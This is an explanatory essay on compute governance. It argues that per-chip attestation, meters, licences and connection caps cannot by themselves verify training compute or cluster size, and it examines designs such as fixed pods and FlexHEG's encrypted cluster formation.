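# Why per-chip guarantees do not add up to limits on AI computing clusters

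## What a single chip can report and what compute limits cover

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing hardware it depends on. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, called accelerators or AI chips, working together for weeks or months. Few companies can make these chips, and their owners have to house, power and cool them, so a government can count them and control who buys them. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone who holds a copy can make another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, its owners can keep others from using it, and anyone can measure how much of it there is.

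Some rules already use that measure. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Regulators get the number from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical means of checking that number in the policies of the EU, the United States or Britain. Many proposals would therefore build the check into the chips. Each chip would count its own operations, sign statements about its own condition, or stop working without a valid licence. A per-chip guarantee is a claim that one chip can prove or enforce about itself.

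### The layers of an AI data center

NVIDIA's H100 accelerator is a good example because its specifications are public. It draws up to 700 watts and has 80 gigabytes of memory in the same package as the processor. According to NVIDIA, data moves between the memory and the processor at 3.35 terabytes per second.

A server usually holds eight H100s, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection between chips, at 900 gigabytes per second for each chip. Traffic for the rest of the data center leaves over PCIe, the standard connector inside computers, at no more than 128 gigabytes per second. A chip exchanges data with its own memory nearly four times as fast as with the other chips in the server, and about 26 times as fast as with anything outside it.

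In the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, NVIDIA extended the fast links between accelerators from a single server to a whole rack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the NVL72, a rack in which switches join 72 accelerators by NVLink. Network cards connect the rack to others through optical cables and a separate set of switches, which make up the data-center network. The newest cards handle about 100 gigabytes per second. Separate networks connect the machines to storage and the internet and let staff monitor them.

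A single site can hold tens of thousands of accelerators. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 H100s, the size of a cluster Amazon's cloud business had announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. Training usually stays within one data center or campus, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers are very interested in combining smaller clusters that are far apart.

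By default, no component in this hierarchy has information about all of it. O'Gara and colleagues note that a server's main processor can access its local connections but may lack information about the wider network, and that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them. An operator can map the whole hierarchy with management software, but the operator controls that software.

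### How a training run spreads over the chips

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure the error in its output, and calculate which way a small change to each parameter would reduce the error. This set of corrections is called the gradient. The chips use it to update the parameters, then start on the next batch. Nearly all the arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices.

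Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,000 H100s. At two bytes per parameter the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes, ten times the memory of one chip, and training needs room for a good deal more than the weights. Engineers therefore divide the work in several ways at once:

- Data parallelism gives separate groups of chips a copy of the model each and different examples to process. The groups average their gradients before each update, so that the copies stay identical.
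- Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different chips, which pass intermediate results down the line.
- Tensor parallelism cuts a single matrix into blocks and spreads the blocks over several chips, which have to exchange partial results all the time.

Link speeds largely determine how work is divided among chips. Tensor parallelism produces so much traffic that engineers try to keep it among chips connected by NVLink, while groups of chips that only average gradients can be further apart. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta divided its work according to the bandwidth and delay between chips.

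Each chip therefore has very little information about the larger job. A chip in the middle of a pipeline receives an array of numbers from one neighbour, multiplies it by the matrices in its memory and sends the result on, without ever receiving the training text. Its instructions arrive as short programs, called kernels, that describe the next piece of arithmetic but need not show what the larger job is. Petrie and Aarne observe that each accelerator, viewed in isolation, may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

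The chips in a cluster can also change during a run. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training and attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware faults. O'Gara and colleagues treat the periodic replacement of failed units as something any scheme for checking large clusters must allow for. A list of the chips that started a run may well not match the chips that finished it.

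### Speed and totals

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a fractional part. Chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second. NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but according to a footnote, this assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros, and the speed without it is half as high. For ordinary training, the peak is about 990 trillion, or roughly 10^15, operations per second. The peak doubles on 8-bit numbers, so an operation count means little without the number format.

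US export rules account for number format through total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second without sparsity, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100, that gives 990 × 16, or about 15,800, and the 8-bit speed leads to the same result. TPP is a rating of the hardware, so it stays the same whether the chip trains a model, forecasts the weather or sits unused.

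Training compute is the total number of operations that contributed to a trained model, regardless of which chips performed them or how many days they took. Sastry and colleagues distinguish this measure of an AI system from measures of computing infrastructure. They also caution that methods for counting training compute are not fully standardised.

The Llama 3 figures show how small one chip's share of a training run can be. If 16,000 H100s had run at their 16-bit peak for all 54 days, they would have performed about 7 × 10^25 operations. The actual total must be lower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Even at peak speed, each chip would have performed under 5 × 10^21 operations, about one two-thousandth of the AI Act's threshold, and would need some 320 years to reach that threshold alone.

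Legislators picked training compute because it tracks a model's ability fairly well and can be known early. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a neural network's performance improves along a smooth mathematical curve as its developers add computation, data and parameters, a pattern now called a scaling law. Developers have acted on this by training models with more computation. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade, and that GPT-4 took about a million times the computation of the first GPT model, from 2018.

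The number of training operations is still only a rough proxy for a model's ability. A better algorithm can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, and Sastry and colleagues warn that a small specialised model can be dangerous even if it took little computation to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 chips, about an eighth as many as Meta used, and DeepSeek's chips had about half the NVLink bandwidth of an H100. Some newer models, including OpenAI's o1, owe part of their performance to extra computation when answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, since the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari's figures.

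### What one chip can prove about itself

Most per-chip guarantees rest on attestation, a signed report by a device about its own identity and state. The chip keeps a private cryptographic key inside it, and outsiders receive the matching public key. Someone who wants a report sends the chip a random number. A security circuit on the chip collects measurements, typically digital fingerprints of the firmware (the low-level code that runs the device), and signs them together with the random number. Including the random number prevents the owner from passing off an old report as a new one. A verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprints with reference values. Intel's documentation calls the chip's side the "attester" and whoever acts on the verifier's answer the "relying party". For NVIDIA's chips, the verifier can be a service that NVIDIA itself runs, using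 reference values that NVIDIA supplies.

Attestation already gives owners of recent NVIDIA hardware two guarantees, one about a chip's identity and one about its firmware state. NVIDIA describes attestation as cryptographic proof that a processor is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. The fields in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include the driver and start-up firmware versions, whether the measurements match the reference values, and whether the random number matches the one sent. Some network cards and NVLink switches can also attest to their own state, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. All of this depends on NVIDIA, which keeps the surrounding security system proprietary and has published no specification for it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how that system works from scattered sources.

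Ansari, drawing on work at the research organisation RAND, places secure metering of a chip's operations among the mechanisms that still need research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough chips in use would have it. He reports that the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power. But their designers meant them for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them, so he considers them the weakest basis for metering against an owner who wants to cheat. A meter could instead count clock cycles, the ticks that pace the processor, though this would show how long a chip was busy and not what it was computing. O'Gara and colleagues relay James Petrie's argument that cycles are easier to count securely and follow the number of training operations closely enough.

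A chip could also give evidence of its location. A server at a known place sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area. An owner who delays the replies only makes the estimate less precise, which a regulator can treat as a warning. Stealing the private key is a more serious attack, because a second chip elsewhere could then impersonate the first.

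The remaining guarantee is that the chip has a valid licence. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence is a signed file that permits a set amount of work, such as a number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the file lists the chip's device number, rejects any licence older than the last one it used, and then counts the work it does. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another licence. Intel already sells a similar service that unlocks processor features for a fee.

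According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), current AI chips do not have location checks or licences of this kind, and chips without suitable firmware cannot gain them later. Proposals for the hardware are older. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, sketched a hardened security module for every high-performance data-center chip. Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in which a separate processor inside a tamper-protected enclosure monitors the accelerator and checks that it follows agreed rules.

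### What regulators want to know

Limits on AI computing concern three quantities, and none of them belongs to a chip.

A model's total training compute is the basis for the AI Act's threshold and for the reporting duty that the United States imposed in 2023 and revoked in 2025. Cluster size is the number of accelerators, or their combined speed, that a developer can use for one task. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Some proposals would cap cluster size by restricting which chips may connect.

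Model identity means which model a cluster trained or is running. A government that has tested one model for dangerous abilities needs to know that the model in use is the same one, and parties to an agreement might allow existing models to run while forbidding the training of new ones. Sastry and colleagues point out that someone who has located an AI data center still cannot tell which models it hosts unless its owner monitors and reports how the computers are used.

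Suppose every guarantee in the previous section worked perfectly. A regulator would hold thousands of truthful reports, each giving one chip's device number, firmware fingerprint, operation count and location. But the rules apply to training runs, clusters and models. A layer above the chip, whether a network switch, a cloud operator, a registry or a cryptographic protocol, has to turn the reports into a statement about those. The remaining questions are why the reports are not enough by themselves and which of these layers a regulator would have to trust.

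## Why facts about each chip do not add up to facts about a cluster

A regulator who wants to know a model's training compute, T, has to work out a sum:

T = Σ f(c, t) × a(c, t), summed over every chip c and every moment t

Here f(c, t) is the number of operations that chip c performed at moment t. The factor a(c, t) is 1 if those operations contributed to the final weights and 0 if they did not. A perfect meter on a chip gives f for that chip, but not the value of a or the list of chips to sum over. The sum also has to include earlier operations, because a run can start from weights that other chips computed months before.

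"Contributed" is meant causally here. Petrie and Aarne count the operations behind a piece of data by adding the operations of the chip that produced it to those of every other chip whose data that chip used.

### One run or ten

A hypothetical developer has 10,000 accelerators, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak. After 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the meter on each chip reads about 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

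If all the chips trained one model, it took 3.1 × 10^25 operations, three times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. If the developer split the chips into ten groups of 1,000 and trained ten unrelated models, each took 3.1 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold. Every chip's meter reading, device number, firmware fingerprint and location is the same in both cases. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the reports whether the chips trained one model or ten, and more accurate or more secure meters would not change that.

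The developer could also have used all 10,000 chips on ten models in turn, for nine days each. Each meter would again read 3.1 × 10^21.

Even if each chip also reported how much data it sent, that may not reveal the size of the cluster. A common way to average gradients is to arrange the chips in a ring, where each chip sends blocks of numbers to the next one and receives blocks from the one before. In a ring of N chips, each chip sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient in every round. That is 1.998 times for 1,000 chips and 1.9998 times for 10,000, so a traffic counter would read almost the same in both cases. The longer ring takes more steps, so the timing might reveal the difference. A record of which chips exchanged data with which would show the cluster's size more reliably, but somebody would have to assemble it from many chips.

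### What the reports leave out

A regulator who wants the sum T needs completeness, attribution, linkage over time and protection against double counting, none of which any chip can supply.

Completeness is the assurance that the reports cover every chip that took part. O'Gara and colleagues warn that without it, a developer could report some devices and conceal others. If the developer in the example leaves out 7,000 of its chips, the other 3,000 send truthful, validly signed reports that add up to 9.3 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

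Far more of the world's AI chips have been traced to an owner than to a building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips, traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch identified the buildings that house only about 3 million of the chips, or 15 percent. It worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and intelligence services should do better. But the paper reports that satellites, which reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s, by its estimate), may miss smaller ones. At the speed in the example, a 10,000-chip cluster reaches 10^25 operations in 29 days, while a 3,000-chip cluster,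 which a satellite might miss, needs about 96.

Finding chips is a separate task from checking those already found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets separate goals for verifying that workloads are declared accurately, that known clusters do no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on chips already being monitored than on hidden ones. For its checks on chip use, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that monitors have already located the vast majority of AI chips.

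Attribution, the factor a in the formula, means assigning a chip's operations to the workload they served. A chip multiplies matrices both when it trains a model and when it uses a finished model to answer questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider sorting chip activity by outside measurements such as power draw, and judge that this would likely be difficult if a state is trying to hide a training run. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer that claims 80 percent of its data center answers questions and 20 percent trains models, when the whole facility is working on one training run. If the developer with 10,000 chips made that claim, its declared training would come to 6.2 × 10^24 operations, and the claim would be consistent with every meter reading.

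Whether a chip's operations count toward a model can depend on what happens after the chip performs them. A chip might use an existing model to write practice problems. By Petrie and Aarne's causal definition, those operations count toward a new model if the developer adds the problems to its training data a month later, but not if the developer deletes them instead. A meter recording the operations cannot also record what the developer does with the problems later. Petrie and Aarne concede that their own method for tracing operations may miss failed attempts at writing such material, which never reach the chips that do the training.

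Linkage over time is the connection between a run and the earlier work it builds on. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, so that training can resume after a failure. A developer can also stop a run, wait, and present the continuation from a checkpoint as a new run. The numbers in a checkpoint do not show how many operations produced them. The developer in the example could train a single model for all 90 days and declare ten unrelated nine-day runs of 3.1 × 10^24 operations each. Petrie and Aarne think that a cloud provider, or reports from secure network hardware, could expose a developer who misstates how many closely connected chips are working together. They add that a developer could still present the parts of one long run as several unrelated runs. A map of the connections would not reveal this, because the chips connect in the same way in both cases.

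The remaining problem is double counting, which makes totals too high. Chips in a cluster pass results back and forth, and each result could carry a count of the work behind it. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip does 2,000 operations and sends its result to another, which does 1,000 more and returns a result labeled 3,000. If the first chip adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 between them. Training involves a great many such exchanges, so the error would grow quickly. Petrie and Aarne's proposed log of operations across chips avoids this by keeping a separate entry for each chip. Adding up the chips' meter readings also avoids the problem as long as each chip is counted once, but a rented chip might appear in both its owner's report and its customer's.

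### A cap on every chip

A regulator might try to avoid having to add up the chips' computation by giving each chip an allowance so small that the whole cluster could not reach the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes tamper-proof caps that shut a chip down when it reaches its limit, and mentions 10^25 operations as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite.

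The allowance per chip is the ceiling divided by the number of chips that might work together. To keep 100,000 chips under 10^25 operations in total, each may do 10^20. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a chip uses that up in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of chips.

| Chips that might work together | Allowance per chip (operations) | Working time before the chip stops |
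|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^22 | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 10^21 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 2.9 days |
| 20.2 million (Epoch's count of frontier chips) | 5 × 10^17 | 21 minutes |

After 2.9 days the chip stops, even if it has only run weather forecasts. The regulator could raise the allowance, but the cap would then restrain only small clusters. With an allowance of 10^22 operations, a chip can work for most of a year, and 100,000 such chips could put 10^27 operations into one model, a hundred times the ceiling. A chip in a forbidden run may do no more work than a chip in ordinary use, so no single allowance can stop the run without also stopping ordinary use.

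Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could split a large run into pieces that each stay under the cap. They call for verification that covers many systems together, and possibly for central licence servers or limits on cluster size.

A licence server makes the cap more practical, because a chip that has used up its allowance can get another. But the cap then only forces the owner to request more, and the licensing authority has to decide whether the requests from 100,000 chips belong to one training run or to hundreds. If each request contains only a device number and an operation count, the authority has no more information than the regulator with the meters had.

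### A limit on each chip's partners

A regulator could limit the size of the cluster instead of limiting operations. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap, under which chips check each other's cryptographic identities before they exchange data. In one version, the cap sets how many other chips each chip may communicate with, which does not by itself limit the size of the cluster.

If each chip may have at most two partners, chips can still form a chain of a million, with chip 2 connected to chips 1 and 3, chip 3 to chips 2 and 4, and so on. Every chip obeys the rule, and data can travel the whole chain because each chip can pass on what it receives. Long chains are slow, but the ring method of averaging gradients needs exactly two partners per chip. With three partners each, the chips can form a branching tree that reaches nearly 200,000 chips within 16 steps of its center. Only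 a limit of one partner per chip caps the size of the cluster, and it caps it at two chips.

To cap the size of the cluster, the chips need to form a closed group, in which every chip holds the same membership list and exchanges data only with chips on it. Any chip that a member can reach, directly or through other chips, is then also on the list. In the chain, chip 2's list named chips 1 and 3 while chip 3's named chips 2 and 4, and because the lists differed, the chain could always grow by one more chip. A chip's own list does not show whether the others hold the same one, so an outside party has to issue a single list or compare them. The fixed set, a design in which chips exchange data at high speed only with a predefined group, relies on a shared list.

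A single chip that appears on two groups' lists can break the separation by passing data between them. O'Gara and colleagues similarly worry that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Even if the separation holds, a closed group limits only how many chips work together at one time. At the speed in the example, a group of 1,000 chips still reaches 10^25 operations in 289 days.

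Computer scientists ran into a similar difficulty when they wanted to certify components one by one and then connect them into a system that keeps secrets. One condition they studied is noninterference, which roughly means that the actions of users with access to secrets don't affect what other users see. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that a family of such conditions generally carries over to the combined system when systems run side by side or when one passes its output to the next, but generally does not under feedback, when the output of each system returns to the other as input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference carries over if there is no feedback, and gave a method for preserving it if there is. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, showed that two systems can each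 meet a related condition, which several practical programming tools enforce, and still be insecure when they run in parallel.

These theorems are about information leaks, so they prove nothing about operation counts. They do show that certifying the parts may establish little about the whole until someone examines the connections, which in a training run constantly carry data in loops. McLean also found a stricter condition, separability, that still holds when parts are connected with feedback. A designer can therefore sometimes choose a rule for the parts that is strong enough to carry over to the whole. For cluster size, the shared membership list is such a rule, but a limit on partners is too weak.

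### Claims that do add up

Some claims about a group follow directly from reports about its members. If the claim "Every chip on this list is in country X" is false, at least one chip is somewhere else, and a truthful report from that chip is enough to show it. Claims that every listed chip runs approved firmware, or that every listed chip is switched off, work the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten use the switched-off case as their last resort. If monitoring leaves doubts about a facility, its operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. This is reliable, but like a very small cap, it also stops all legitimate work.

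The claim that no model took more than 10^25 operations is different, because it can be false without any chip having done anything unusual. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides terms for this difference. It describes a system by the set of all its possible executions and calls the record of one execution a trace. Some rules apply to each trace separately. For example, a single trace is enough to show a violation of "the system never writes to the network after reading a file." Other rules, called hyperproperties, apply only to the set as a whole. The paper's example is a limit of one second on the average response time over all executions. Whether a trace with a two-second delay is acceptable depends on how fast the other traces are.

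If we treat each chip's log as a trace, location is a property of each log, but training compute is like average response time, because whether 3.1 × 10^21 operations on one chip are acceptable depends on what the other chips did. The analogy is loose, since traces are alternative histories of one system and chips work side by side. Clarkson and Schneider also study what happens when programmers make a specification more concrete, which is different from connecting separate parts. Training compute is in one way harder to determine than average response time, because all the traces are enough to calculate the average, but all 10,000 chip logs are not enough to calculate the training compute of any model.

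Facts about each chip do give an upper bound, because a model trained on a set of chips during some period cannot have received more operations in that period than all the chips performed together. A regulator who uses this total does not need to know which operations served which workload, because including operations from other workloads can only make the total too high. Double counting also makes it too high. The regulator still has to count every chip, since a missing one makes the total too low, and has to add the operations behind any older checkpoint the developer started from.

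For small owners, the bound can be enough. An owner of 3,000 chips running at the speed in the example performs 9.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, so no division of the work could push a new model over 10^25. A very small owner does not need meters, because a reliable chip count and the elapsed time are enough to bound the total. An H100 cannot exceed its peak speed, so fewer than about 1,300 of them, working in 16-bit arithmetic, stay under 10^25 operations over 90 days.

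The bound is too loose for a large owner. The developer with 10,000 chips has a total of 3.1 × 10^25 operations, which could be one forbidden run or ten permitted ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest tightening the bound by having the data center keep a register of what its chips did. A verifier checks the entries, for example by rerunning part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. The owner then argues that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. In this case, the verifier would have to confirm that about two-thirds of the operations went into permitted work before the remainder fell below 10^25. Scher and Thiergart call this argument non-trivial for most ways of classifying workloads and consider the whole task difficult.

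The bound also covers only the chips on the list, and developers can pool their chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Two owners with 3,000 chips apiece would each pass the 90-day test above, but their combined total is 1.9 × 10^25. A regulator who applies the test to each owner separately has to know that the owners are really separate.

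In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur examined a general form of this problem, in networks whose computers know each other only through messages. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many unless all parties have nearly equal resources and all test each other at the same time, which he considers unrealistic for large systems. Testing computing power with puzzles does not prevent this, because a party with ten times the minimum computing power can solve the puzzles set for ten participants. A developer with 10,000 accelerators could therefore pass for ten companies with 1,000 each.

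Built-in keys largely prevent one chip from being counted as several, since signatures from two different keys show that two reports came from two devices. Douceur points out that hardware keys still depend on a trusted agency to establish identity, which for NVIDIA's chips is NVIDIA. Developers and training runs have no built-in keys. If ten customer accounts each rent 1,000 chips, the chips' signatures cannot show whether the accounts belong to ten developers or one. Only someone who checks the customers, such as the cloud operator, can find that out.

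## Designs that restrict which chips can connect

A closed group of chips needs hardware that enforces its membership list, and no such hardware is on sale. Ansari points out that the H100's NVLink connections already give a group of chips fast links to each other, but that nothing yet enforces a limit on traffic to chips outside the group. The proposals below therefore exist only on paper. Such designs can show that known cryptography is enough for the task, which parts are missing and roughly what they would cost, but not how often the hardware would mistakenly shut down an honest owner's cluster, or how long it would resist an owner with a laboratory and a supply of chips to practise on.

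Policy writers still often propose connection limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found limits on bandwidth or delay between chips in five of them. Ansari traces one version to a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. In that version, chips would exchange less than one gigabyte per second with anything outside a group authorised in advance. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) cites a Commerce Department request from October 2023 as a sign that the US government was interested in building governance into chips.

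### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

The fixed set design comes from a 2024 RAND study by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a builder assembles chips into a pod and authorises each chip to interconnect only with the others in that pod. Each pod relies on a hardware root of trust, a protected circuit whose keys the owner cannot change. The chips stop working if they detect altered firmware or extra chips. A slow link to the outside lets the pod load data and deliver results.

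In the strict form of this design, the builder fixes a pod's membership in advance, so nobody can authorise a change. That is a problem when chips fail as often as they did in Meta's Llama 3 training run. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can securely update a pod's membership to replace broken hardware.

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips in sealed enclosures that hold many accelerators, so that the unit keeps working after a few failures. They expect this to be easier in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, where every chip connects through central switches, than in clusters of Google's TPU chips, which form a grid. In a grid, traffic has to go around a failed chip.

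Alternatively, an authority could sign a new membership list that replaces the broken chip with a new one. The chips would have to reject older lists, as they reject older licences in the licensing scheme. But the authority could also sign a list that adds a chip without removing one, so the limit on the pod's size would depend on the authority's records.

The adjustable cap is more flexible than a fixed set. Each chip checks its partners' identities and counts them, and only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorise a change to the cap. The chips check the cap's value periodically and reduce or stop their communication if it has gone down. Replacing a failed chip should also be easier, because the cap limits how many partners a chip has, not which ones. A new chip with a valid identity can take the old one's place without a new authorisation.

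A cap on each chip's partners does not limit the size of the cluster, because chips can form long chains. O'Gara and colleagues also describe the cap as a limit on the total number of connected chips, or on the total bandwidth between them. That would limit the cluster, but no chip can calculate the total from its own connections. Lowering the cap is also difficult if the regulator's order has to travel over the owner's network, since the owner could block it. An expiry date on each authorisation would solve this, but authorisations would then need regular renewal.

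*Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests finer control, in which two chips may communicate only with the explicit permission of a "governor". Permission could require signatures from several governors, so that no single party controls the chips. A governor that approves every connection would have a complete map of the cluster, which no individual chip has. It would have 10,000 connections to approve in a ring of 10,000 chips, and nearly 50 million if every chip exchanged data with every other.

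### How slow the outside link has to be

All these designs must set a limit on the traffic that may leave the group. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues left the choice of limit to further research and warned that limits could also affect work other than AI training. Two years later, Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limit would stop frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing.

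Bandwidth thresholds differ by a factor of twelve. The proposal that Ansari traces to the Commerce Department would set a limit of one gigabyte per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets a threshold of 25 gigabits per second between machines, or about 3.1 gigabytes. The reporting rule that the United States revoked in 2025 used 100 gigabits, or 12.5 gigabytes. The treaty and the reporting rule use bandwidth to define which clusters count, while the Commerce proposal would slow the traffic. The draft treaty also counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place or "networked to perform workloads together", however slow the link, and measuring bandwidth cannot show whether chips meet that second condition.

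The effect of a limit of one gigabyte per second depends on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole pod. Llama 3's gradient, like its weights, takes up 810 gigabytes. If many pods each train a copy of the model and average their gradients in a ring, each pod sends almost twice that, about 1,600 gigabytes, for every update. If the limit applies to each chip, a pod of 64 chips can send 64 gigabytes per second and needs about 25 seconds, while a pod of 1,000 chips needs 1.6 seconds. If the limit applies to the whole pod, the exchange takes 27 minutes for a pod of any size.

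Pod size also determines whether a copy of the model fits in one pod. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little even for the model's weights, so a developer with pods of eight would have to spread each copy over several pods. Chips that share a copy exchange far more data than the gradients alone. The same limit could therefore be a serious obstacle or a minor delay, depending on pod size. The calculation assumes that the developer exchanges complete gradients after every update, and methods for training over slow links relax that assumption.

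### Where the map of the cluster comes from

A limit on cluster size also needs a component with information about the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues consider putting the limit in the chips, the networking equipment or the management software, and find a problem with each.

Network cards and switches detect only their direct neighbours. A switch with 32 servers plugged into it lists those 32 servers and perhaps some other switches, whether the whole cluster has 100 servers or 2,000. To map the cluster, somebody has to collect the lists from all the cards and switches and join them where they overlap. If the list from one switch is missing, everything that connects only through that switch is missing from the map.

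Management software already lets operators restrict which chips can connect. NVIDIA has three such products, one for the framework that training programs use, one for the network and one for the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues think such software may be the simplest solution for a friendly owner, but they doubt that a regulator could use it to enforce a limit without giving an unfriendly owner easy ways to tamper. Data centers have different layouts and suppliers, so a single scheme may not fit them all. Limits in the networking equipment might also interfere with other work that uses it.

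Encryption can limit a cluster to chips that have the right keys, without anyone tracing cables. If each chip encrypts everything it sends, a chip without the right key cannot read the data, even if a cable connects the two.

### FlexHEG's encrypted cluster formation

Petrie and Aarne worked this idea out as part of FlexHEG. The processor that checks the rules, called the guarantee processor, monitors everything that enters or leaves the accelerator through an interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions. The devices form a cluster in seven steps:

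1. The operator declares a graph, which is a list of the devices that may send data to each other, with a unique ID for each device and a direction for each connection.
2. The guarantee processor on each device reads the graph and picks out the devices it needs to send data to.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices, either from an external authority, which can refuse, or from a table stored on the device.
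4. It generates a random session key, a temporary key for encrypting its own outgoing data, and loads the key into its encryption circuit.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends the results to the recipients.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys meant for it. It can also check that the authority has approved the senders.
7. It loads the approved session keys into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

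In a ring of three chips, A sends data to B, B to C, and C to A. A looks up B's public key, encrypts its own session key with it, and sends the encrypted key to B. B can then decrypt A's data. If the owner plugs a fourth chip into the same switch, that chip may receive A's packets but cannot decrypt them.

The protocol uses slow public-key encryption only to set up the cluster, and encrypts the data with a faster method, AES-GCM. Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. If 1,000 chips all exchange data, they use 1,000 session keys, compared with about 500,000 if each pair had its own key.

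The drawback is that every recipient holds the sender's key. One compromised device could read whatever its senders transmit under those keys and forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a digest of its past transmissions with its private key, which the recipients do not have. This exposes forgeries but does not stop a compromised device from reading messages, and the check has to allow for lost packets.

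Some switches do part of the arithmetic, for instance by combining data from several chips. Such a switch would have to be a FlexHEG device with its own keys to decrypt the data, compute on it and encrypt the result. A switch that only forwards packets needs no keys, and nobody has to trust it with the data.

### Who hands out the keys

In step 3, the choice between an external authority and a local table determines whether anyone can limit the cluster's size.

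With an external authority, each guarantee processor requests permission to send data to the devices on its list. The authority returns a certificate of approval and the public keys, and it can attach limits on bandwidth or time. Petrie and Aarne note that a government could require all FlexHEG devices to report their cluster configuration this way before starting work. The authority can see which devices connect but not the data they exchange, because the devices generate the session keys themselves.

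The authority still has to determine how individual links combine. Suppose each of 100,000 chips asks to send data to the next chip in a ring. Each request is modest, so an authority that judged them one at a time would approve the whole ring. To enforce a cap of 10,000 chips, it would have to work out, before approving each link, how many chips would then be connected, directly or through other chips. It would also have to keep records over time, because one approved group could continue from another's checkpoint. Petrie and Aarne propose a log of operations across chips to address that problem.

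In the decentralised version, each guarantee processor looks up the public keys in its own table, which keeps the owner's cluster layout private. Petrie and Aarne expect the table to come from the accelerator's manufacturer, and NVIDIA already supports something similar for checking attestation on offline machines.

The table can show that a recipient is a genuine FlexHEG device, but not how many other devices have joined. If it lists every FlexHEG device ever made, any number of them can form a cluster. If it lists only 1,000, the result is a fixed set, and whoever wrote the table chose its size. An operator could also give different graphs to different devices. A table lookup would not reveal the mismatch, but an external authority that compared the requests could.

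In both versions, the party that hands out the keys is the aggregation layer, because only it can turn a check on single chips into a limit on a cluster. The chips enforce whatever that party decides, so a dishonest key provider could even add the key of an unprotected machine, and the chips would accept that machine as a genuine member.

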